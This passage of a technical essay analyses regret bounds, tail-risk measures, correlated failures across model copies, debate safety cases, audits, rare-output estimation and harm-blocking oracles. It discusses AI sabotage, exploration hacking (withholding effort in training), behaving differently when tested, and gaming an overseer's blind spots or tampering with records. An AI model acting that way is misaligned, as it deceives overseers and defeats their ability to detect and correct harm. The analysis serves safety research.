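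Some preconditions might arise through accidents or other people's actions, which spreads the loss over more steps. Let q be the chance that each missing precondition arises anyway, independently of the others. Once j preconditions are in place, the chance of catastrophe under aligned decisions is q^(100−j). Each charge is the increase in that chance times 1,000,000.

| q | Charge for the first precondition | Charge for the last | Chance of catastrophe if the system is aligned throughout |
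|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 500,000 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 3,700 | 10,000 | 37% |

When q is 0.5, the last seven steps account for more than 99% of the loss. In this model, ρ falls to a hundredth of the damage only if the catastrophe is already 37% likely with an aligned system. If an aligned system would reliably avoid the catastrophe, some of the last steps must have very large charges.

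The formal definition therefore classes this case as high-stakes, even though a record of the first 99 steps would contain no losses at all.

A designer could instead charge 10,000 for every precondition from the start. The total charge would then always be at least the actual harm, and ρ would be only 10,000. But a regret bound that allows √T preconditions allows all 100 after 10,000 decisions. A fixed cap of 99 would prevent the catastrophe in a run of any length, if the designer knows what to count as a precondition.

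### Decline in small pieces

Christiano warned about a gradual decline through thousands of steps that people do not understand. In that case, the loss from each step really is small. Suppose that 1,000 decisions can each destroy 100 units of value, out of a total of 100,000. With a delay of one step, the low-stakes bound is about 3,200, so a learner that met it would lose only about 3% of the total. But if the overseer cannot see the harm and scores every decision as harmless, the learner can destroy all 100,000 units with no measured regret. The bound is therefore useful here only if the scores are accurate, whereas in the precondition case it would not be useful even with perfect scores.

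### Subadditive risk and superadditive harm

Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of a total loss is at most the sum of the CVaRs of the individual losses, but this bound need not hold for the harm that the total loss causes. For policy A, which loses 1 with a 1% chance on each decision, the CVaR of the total loss over 10,000 decisions is about 120 at α = 5%. If harm is the square of the total loss, its CVaR is about 14,500. A designer who judged each decision alone would count each loss as a harm of 1² = 1 and add up 10,000 CVaRs of 0.2 to get 2,000, about a seventh of the true figure.

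Applying CVaR directly to the harm from a whole run gives the right answer. Caps on expected harm or on the chance of catastrophe also work when applied to the whole run. But scoring whole runs provides few samples and doesn't show which decisions need to change.

### Carrying harm in the state

A designer can restore feedback on each decision by including accumulated harm in the state. If total harm is the square of the number of errors, a system that has made n errors incurs a loss of 2n + 1 for the next one, so the losses again add up to the total harm. Planning methods that track a running total, such as the augmented-state algorithms for CVaR, can then use these losses.

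*Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) gives a general model of this kind. The history after round t is

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,

where xₜ is the learner's choice, A controls how much of the past remains, B controls the effect of the new choice, and the loss depends on hₜ. Suppose that h is a single number, B = 1 and the loss is h itself. If A = 0.9, one unit of damage shrinks by 10% per round and costs at most 10 in total. If A = 1, it costs 1 in every remaining round.

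The larger state can make learning much harder. If the 100 preconditions are interchangeable, the system only has to track how many are in place, from 0 to 100. If it matters which ones are in place, it has to distinguish about 10³⁰ combinations. If the damage is permanent, no policy can return the system from one error to none, so the standard √T bound for MDPs no longer applies. Bounds for repeated episodes still apply if the damage disappears at the end of each episode.

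### Policy regret

Ordinary regret has a related weakness when the environment reacts to the learner. In each round, it compares the learner's action with an alternative after the same history, even if playing the alternative from the start would have produced a different history. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's total loss with the total loss from playing the alternative from the start, taking into account how the environment would have reacted.

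Ordinary regret and policy regret differ in an environment much like the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where the first action alone decides whether the loss in every later round is 1 or 0. Later actions make no difference, so ordinary regret is zero, but policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. No learner can therefore guarantee sublinear policy regret when the environment's memory is unlimited.

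Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If an action causes every option to have a loss of 1 in the next round, repeating that action keeps regret low while losses accumulate.

They obtain a positive result if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner uses "mini-batches":

1. It divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
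2. It chooses one action for each batch and repeats it throughout.
3. It gives the batch's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as a single observation.

Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier actions. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √J, m = 1, T = 1,000,000 and τ = 100, the bound is 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. In general it is of order T^(2/3). *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no bandit algorithm can improve on this order, apart from logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that seeing the losses of all the actions does not improve the order either.

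A catastrophe that depends on 100 consecutive actions corresponds to m = 99. Batches of 100 rounds then give a useless bound, but batches of about 3,400 reduce it to about 91,000, or 0.09 per round. But if an action supplies one precondition each time, repeating it 3,400 times causes the catastrophe. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the loss in any round is at most 1 and that past actions eventually stop affecting losses, so it is better suited to damage that heals.

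More recent results for games in which other players react to the learner also require the effects of past events to fade. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that even a memory of one round can make sublinear regret impossible when players respond to each other's moves. A player can copy information about an early event into each new action, so the event can influence play indefinitely. Environmental damage can persist in the same way if each day's conditions depend on the day before.

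Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of older events shrinks exponentially, a condition they call "almost necessary". If that influence halves each round and the last ten rounds are held fixed, earlier history can change the probability of any action by only about 0.05% of its value. An irreparable loss doesn't fit this assumption, because its influence never fades.

Policy regret can be high even when the opponent has limited memory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that it can be of order T until T reaches the number of policies available to the learner. With two actions in each of 20 situations, the learner has more than a million policies. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, achieves order √T under stronger conditions. The opponent must follow a fixed rule whose response changes smoothly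 with the learner's policy, and its memory must be bounded or fade geometrically. The smoothness condition excludes opponents that react abruptly to a tiny change in policy.

### Global cost functions

Another approach replaces the sum of losses with a cost that depends on how the losses combine. *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions* (Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2009) studies a learner that divides work among several machines in each round and then sees how heavily the work loads each machine. One global cost is the makespan, the load on the busiest machine. If each round's work would put a load of 2 on one machine or 1 on another, minimising the total load sends all the work to the second machine, which then carries a load of 1 per round. Minimising the makespan sends it only two thirds of the work, so each machine carries a load of 2/3 per round.

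The learner's cost approaches that of the best fixed division at a rate of √(k/T) if the cost is a convex function of the loads and the best achievable cost is a concave function of them.

These conditions exclude many superadditive harms. The makespan doubles when all loads double, and any cost with this property is convex exactly when it is subadditive and concave exactly when it is superadditive. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that average regret does not vanish in the worst case for a wide class of concave costs. One such cost, for two machines with loads a and b, is (√a + √b)². One unit of load on a single machine gives a cost of 1, but one unit on each gives a cost of 4.

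Their method can handle a sum of squared loads, which is both convex and superadditive, but it squares average loads rather than totals. With 1,000 errors over 1,000,000 decisions, the average is 0.001 and its square is one in a million, while the square of the total is 1,000,000. A guarantee that the squared average approaches its minimum therefore does little to limit the squared total. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) relaxes the conditions on the cost by changing the benchmark, but it also applies the cost to averages.

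### Copies that fail together

Errors can also combine across copies of a system. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model. In each round, every copy makes one decision and has a 1% chance of error. Up to 49 errors in a round do little harm, but 50 or more cause a catastrophe.

A shared fault occasionally makes all the copies err at once. Otherwise the copies err independently, at a rate that keeps each copy's overall error rate at 1%. The next table shows what happens as the shared fault accounts for more of the errors.

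| Share of errors due to the shared fault | Expected errors per round | Expected squared errors per round | Chance of catastrophe per round | Chance over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 110 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1% | 10 | 210 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| All | 10 | 10,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |

Average regret is 0.01 per decision in every row. In the second row, the correlation between two copies' errors is only about 0.01, so a test that compared pairs of copies could easily miss the fault.

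Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that shows why adding copies does not solve this. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and average correlation r, the variance of their average error is

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. With r = 0.01 and 1,000 copies, the second is ten times as large as the first.

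Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the difference between price and true value did not explain. About half of a single model's variance in this part would remain no matter how many models were added, and pairs of more capable models were more correlated. In simulated markets, this similarity was useful when the agents had accurate information, but pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when they all read the same misleading commentary.

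CVaR across a group of copies has a similar minimum. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a shared fault that has probability p and adds M to every agent's harm. If p is at most α, the CVaR of the average harm per agent approaches Mp/α plus the mean harm from independent errors as the group grows. Without the fault, it approaches only that mean. With p = 0.1%, M = 1 and α = 5%, the fault adds 0.02 to the limit but only 0.001 to expected harm.

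Nagaraj and Lee also let agents react to one another. Each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies average harm by 1/(1 − λ). In a large group, a constant λ raises the average without creating a heavier tail, but a λ that rises under stress creates a common risk even if the agents share no fault. Suppose that harm is the number of errors, λ is normally 0, and stress raises λ to 0.9. The error rate rises from 1% to 10%, and 1,000 copies go from about 10 errors per round to about 100, above the threshold of 50. These values are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave measuring such effects in real deployments as an open problem.

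Using different models may not make errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models on one leaderboard gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

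Majority voting among models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These tests measure agreement on exam questions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a whole group of deployed systems would fail at once. An operator would have to record errors by round as well as by copy to estimate this. In the example with 1,000 copies, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 rounds creates a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds, and most 1,000-round records would not contain the fault.

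## What these guarantees require of the overseer

Every criterion for limiting rare harm relies on information from an overseer. Minimising CVaR or keeping to a cap requires a score for each loss, and learning from a mentor requires the mentor to know what to do. When an AI system does work that people struggle to judge, the overseer will probably be a combination of people and other AI systems. The guarantees can then be no better than that overseer's judgement.

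### A research agent trained by debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through one such deployment in detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works for about 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or hidden bugs that lead to false results.

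In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. In this plan, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement. On a complex question, the debaters split the argument into smaller claims and pursue only one branch, so the judge rules only on the last small claim. A skilled debater will steer towards the weakest point in the other side's argument, so the judge may pick the right side even if it could not assess the whole argument.

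The plan has four steps:

1. Developers choose a low-stakes deployment, where a few bad actions can do only limited damage.
2. They train the agent by debate, under rules that make honesty the best strategy for both sides.
3. They gather evidence that the agent is not holding back. A model could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking).
4. They continue training during deployment. Debates evaluate every action, and developers retrain the agent every k steps.

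Online training, the last step, keeps the agent's error rate from rising when its tasks change. It also removes much of the benefit of behaving well only in training, because the agent faces the same rewards during deployment.

Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to regard the setting as low-stakes. The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, and the resets make it hard for the agent to build up a plan over many tasks. The questions exclude value judgements, on which human judges are more likely to be biased, and the agent is not vastly more capable than people. A separate checking model debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

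Repeated checks help much less if the judge has a consistent bias. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of false papers. If its errors are independent, a false paper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five debates. If it always accepts the same 10%, then 10% of false papers still pass all five.

### What errors do to the regret bound

Debate leaves the agent with some error rate, ε′. Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound that includes it:

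O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where the first term is Christiano's low-stakes bound, with ρ as the cap on harm per decision and k as the retraining delay. Suppose the constant is 1, ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%. Over 1,000,000 decisions, each term is 10,000. Over 100,000,000, the first is 100,000 and the second is 1,000,000. The bound on average regret therefore approaches 0.01 instead of zero, and a longer deployment cannot reduce it further.

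The safety case also assumes that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions within one task. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as the worst possible, then argue that the agent will make fewer than Z errors in a task. An average error rate only weakly supports this claim, because errors can cluster. If Z is 50, an agent that makes 50 errors in one task out of five and none in the others averages only 10 per task.

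### If the stakes were high

The argument depends on four claims: that training has taught the agent to debate well, that good debating makes it mostly honest, that its error rate stays low during deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors.

The claim about tolerating errors fails by definition if one action can cause a catastrophe. The claim about a stable error rate fails too, because retraining happens only after a mistake. Before deployment, the developers would need evidence that the agent would also behave well outside training.

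Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This might keep the error rate stable, but it would not make errors tolerable. They also hope that methods for finding situations where a model misbehaves could produce training data that closely resembles deployment.

Even the low-stakes argument is incomplete, because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. Buhl and colleagues also expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, and they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It is still useful because it shows what a stronger argument would have to prove.

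### What an audit can find

Developers could test a simulated judge by having people check a random sample of actions. This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions with a failure rate of 0.00001, and people check 1% of the actions. About ten failures occur, and the sample contains 0.1 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. For a 95% chance of checking at least one failure, people would have to check about 30% of the actions.

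A clean audit is also consistent with far more failures than actually occurred. After 10,000 checks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/10,000, which allows up to about 300 failures in the full million.

To certify a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, an auditor needs n independent trials without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This gives

n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p,

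or about 3,000,000 trials for a rate of 0.000001. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,700,000. One in a million is also the allowance per decision when a 1% budget covers 10,000 decisions, so certifying that budget takes as many clean trials as 300 complete deployments. If the auditor recognises only half of all failures, it takes 600.

These figures assume that trials are independent and resemble deployment, which is often false:

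- **Failures may depend on the situation.** Suppose a system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 10 million test cases but one in 10,000 real ones. It has a 74% chance of passing 3,000,000 trials, although its real failure rate is 100 times the certified limit.
- **Test cases may repeat.** If the 3,000,000 trials consist of 3,000 situations tested 1,000 times each, they count as only 3,000 trials for failures that depend on the situation. The upper limit is then one in 1,000.
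- **The system may choose when to fail.** If it can recognise a test, clean trials show only how it behaves in tests, and more of them do not help.

Auditors can reduce the last problem by randomly sampling real actions after the system has taken them, so that it can't predict which ones they will check. But they then discover a catastrophe only after it has happened.

### When the overseer misses the worst cases

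An audit can also fail because the overseer looks at a harmful action and sees nothing wrong. The judged loss, which the learner minimises, is then lower than the true loss. Random errors in judgement tend to average out over training, but systematic ones do not.

In a hypothetical example, policy D loses 20 in 5% of runs and nothing in the rest. Policy E loses 2 in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the remaining 1%, but the overseer does not recognise the large losses and records them as zero.

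| | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| Judged mean loss | 1 | 2 |
| Judged CVaR at 5% | 20 | 2 |
| True mean loss | 1 | 12 |
| True CVaR at 5% | 20 | 202 |

A learner that minimises judged CVaR picks policy E, whose true CVaR is ten times that of policy D, while a learner that minimises the judged mean picks D. Minimising CVaR does worse here because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes the overseer can see, which steers the learner from visible mistakes towards hidden disasters. A cap of 2 on expected harm would not rule out E, because its judged mean is just under 2.

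The overseer does not have to be very good to avoid this. If it recognised a random 10% of the large losses, policy E's judged CVaR would rise to about 22 and the learner would choose policy D. The danger is a kind of harm that the overseer never recognises. Training can make such harm more common, because it rewards whatever the overseer scores well.

### Estimating rare outputs

Ordinary testing needs millions of trials because most of them are uneventful. Several methods concentrate on the outputs of interest instead.

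One of these is importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered process in which the event is common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and an altered version does so once in ten. A thousand samples from the altered version contain about 100 harmful answers. If their average weight is 1/10,000, the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000.

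Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three small language models. The methods estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

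They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which predicts rare outputs from the model's internal activity. The more successful version of activation extrapolation splits the activity for each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can combine the parts from 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial examples. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

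Importance sampling, however, has to find inputs that trigger the event, and it often returns an estimate of zero when it can't. To score these zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment.

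They also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six stages, each with a 10% chance given the one before. The method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

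Wu and Hilton used a standard score, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry suits a safety budget, where an underestimate lets a system take on too much risk.

Both studies concern single tokens, random inputs and small models. Real harm usually involves long responses or a series of actions.

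### Estimating harmful responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied complete responses from five safety-trained models to 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

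Angell and colleagues then made each model less safe by changing its internal activity, and used the altered versions for importance sampling. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

The estimates also changed greatly with small differences in wording. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would respond harmfully was about one in a million, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. A certificate for one wording therefore gives little information about another with the same meaning.

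*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. It pauses the model partway through writing many responses and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies the likelier ones and drops many of the others, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group keeps the same total probability.

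Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and together have a probability of 1%. The method might replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002. If five of the copies become harmful and no other response does, the estimated probability of harm is 0.0001. The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it vary more.

One test estimated the probability of a toxic ending to a children's story, which was about 0.0000124. The average estimate from one of the best versions was within 5% of that figure. However, the figure came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it could easily be off by a quarter. Individual runs also varied by more than the probability they were estimating. Ordinary sampling would have needed only about twice as many samples for the same precision.

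The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the new probability by up to 58%, because its samples had concentrated on the original kind of harm. The best versions of the new method stayed within about 3%. This helps an overseer who later recognises a new kind of harm, though it doesn't reveal harms nobody has recognised.

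### Forecasting from smaller samples

Deployed systems receive far more requests than developers can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst request in a large deployment from a small sample. For each test request they estimate p, the chance of a harmful response. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect this line to continue beyond the data.

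Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of a harmful response, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. Under the straight-line rule, each tenfold increase in requests reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The last exponent gives a forecast of about a 1.7% chance, although no request in the sample came close to that.

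Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts of the chance of specific harmful answers were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

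These errors are acceptable for deciding where to test further, but too large for a tight safety budget. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, but attackers change their requests when they see what works. The ten highest scores may also not include any from a separate, more dangerous group of requests.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar way and accurately predicted the worst request in an unseen set. But the test was fairly easy because they divided 7,725 paraphrases at random, so nearly every unseen request had a paraphrase in the sample.

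All of these methods need a reliable test for the event. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, the measured rate is about 1,000 times too high. If the judge misses a kind of harm entirely, the measured rate of that harm is zero. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

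### Bounding the chance of harm before acting

An overseer could assess each action just before the system takes it, instead of measuring a failure rate in advance. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how to bound the chance of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to consulting a committee when one unknown member is right. The most pessimistic member's estimate of the chance of harm can't be lower than the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit.

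In their version the members are theories, each with a probability that rises or falls with the evidence. For data that may change over time, the method works as follows:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction c of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action.
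4. If this is above a limit, it blocks the action.

If c is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at all times. The bound then holds for every action. If the true theory starts with probability 0.001 and δ is 1%, c must be below 0.00001.

Such a small cutoff lets very unlikely theories block an action. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the chance of harm under them is 0%, 0.1% and 20%, respectively. The average chance of harm is about 0.003%, but the bound is 20%.

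Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a bandit problem where a reward above a threshold made the bandit explode and ended the run. With a small c, the method blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With a large c, it often underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. The method limits only the risk of each single action, so permitted risks can still add up over a run.

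The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the original list and the probabilities to be exact. In practice a neural network would have to approximate them, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with excessive caution and the difficulty of defining harm in ordinary language.

They also address the gap between judged and true loss. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish between the two theories. With a small enough c, both probably stay on the list until the records first fail. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the method can block the first attempt to tamper. It protects less well when the overseer has never recorded a certain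 harm correctly.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An AI system that estimates harm could itself be misaligned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training such a system only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after people use its predictions. If the system predicts that releasing an answer would increase the chance of harm too much compared with staying silent, it withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

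Training is provably unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. The reasoning is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in training favours them.

The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, or hazards that do not appear in the data. It also assumes that harm requires many coordinated errors, much as the debate safety case assumes that sabotage requires Z bad actions. If one honest underestimate is enough to permit a catastrophe, neither argument rules out that catastrophe.

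### What oversight can supply

The criteria differ in what they need from an overseer, and some of those needs are easier to meet than others.

| Criterion | What it needs | What people and AI systems can supply |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, or a cap on expected harm | Observed costs, accurate for the largest losses | Scores for every action, with blind spots that may include the worst cases |
| No violations while learning | A known safe fallback | Often available for advice and research, less often for systems that must act continuously |
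| A budget for the chance of catastrophe | Risk estimates that are not too low | Estimates for events that a judge can recognise, sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe | Estimates precise enough to rank near-ties | Nothing close to the required precision |
| Learning from a mentor | A reliable mentor and a measure of similarity | Expert demonstrations at high cost, and imperfect detectors of unfamiliar inputs |

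The research agent has an unusually good fallback, because the company can discard a paper and do without the result, whereas a system that controls a power grid can't simply stop.

A mentor is harder to provide. Each of the agent's tasks would take a person 5 to 15 working days, so demonstrating 100 would take 500 to 1,500. The mentor's reliability is also difficult to establish. A run of a million decisions may require a mentor with a risk of one in 100 million per decision, and confirming that level of risk with 95% confidence takes about 300 million decisions without a failure. A person making 1,000 decisions a day, 250 days a year, would need 1,200 years to make that many.

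Debate requires less of the overseer than mentoring does in one respect, because a judge has to recognise a good answer rather than produce one. It is therefore better suited to work beyond human ability, where no mentor could show the agent what to do. But under the mentor theorems, an agent can avoid catastrophe without anyone scoring its actions, whereas debate depends on the judge's scores. Replacing the mentor with a judge therefore brings back the problem of harms that the judge can't see.
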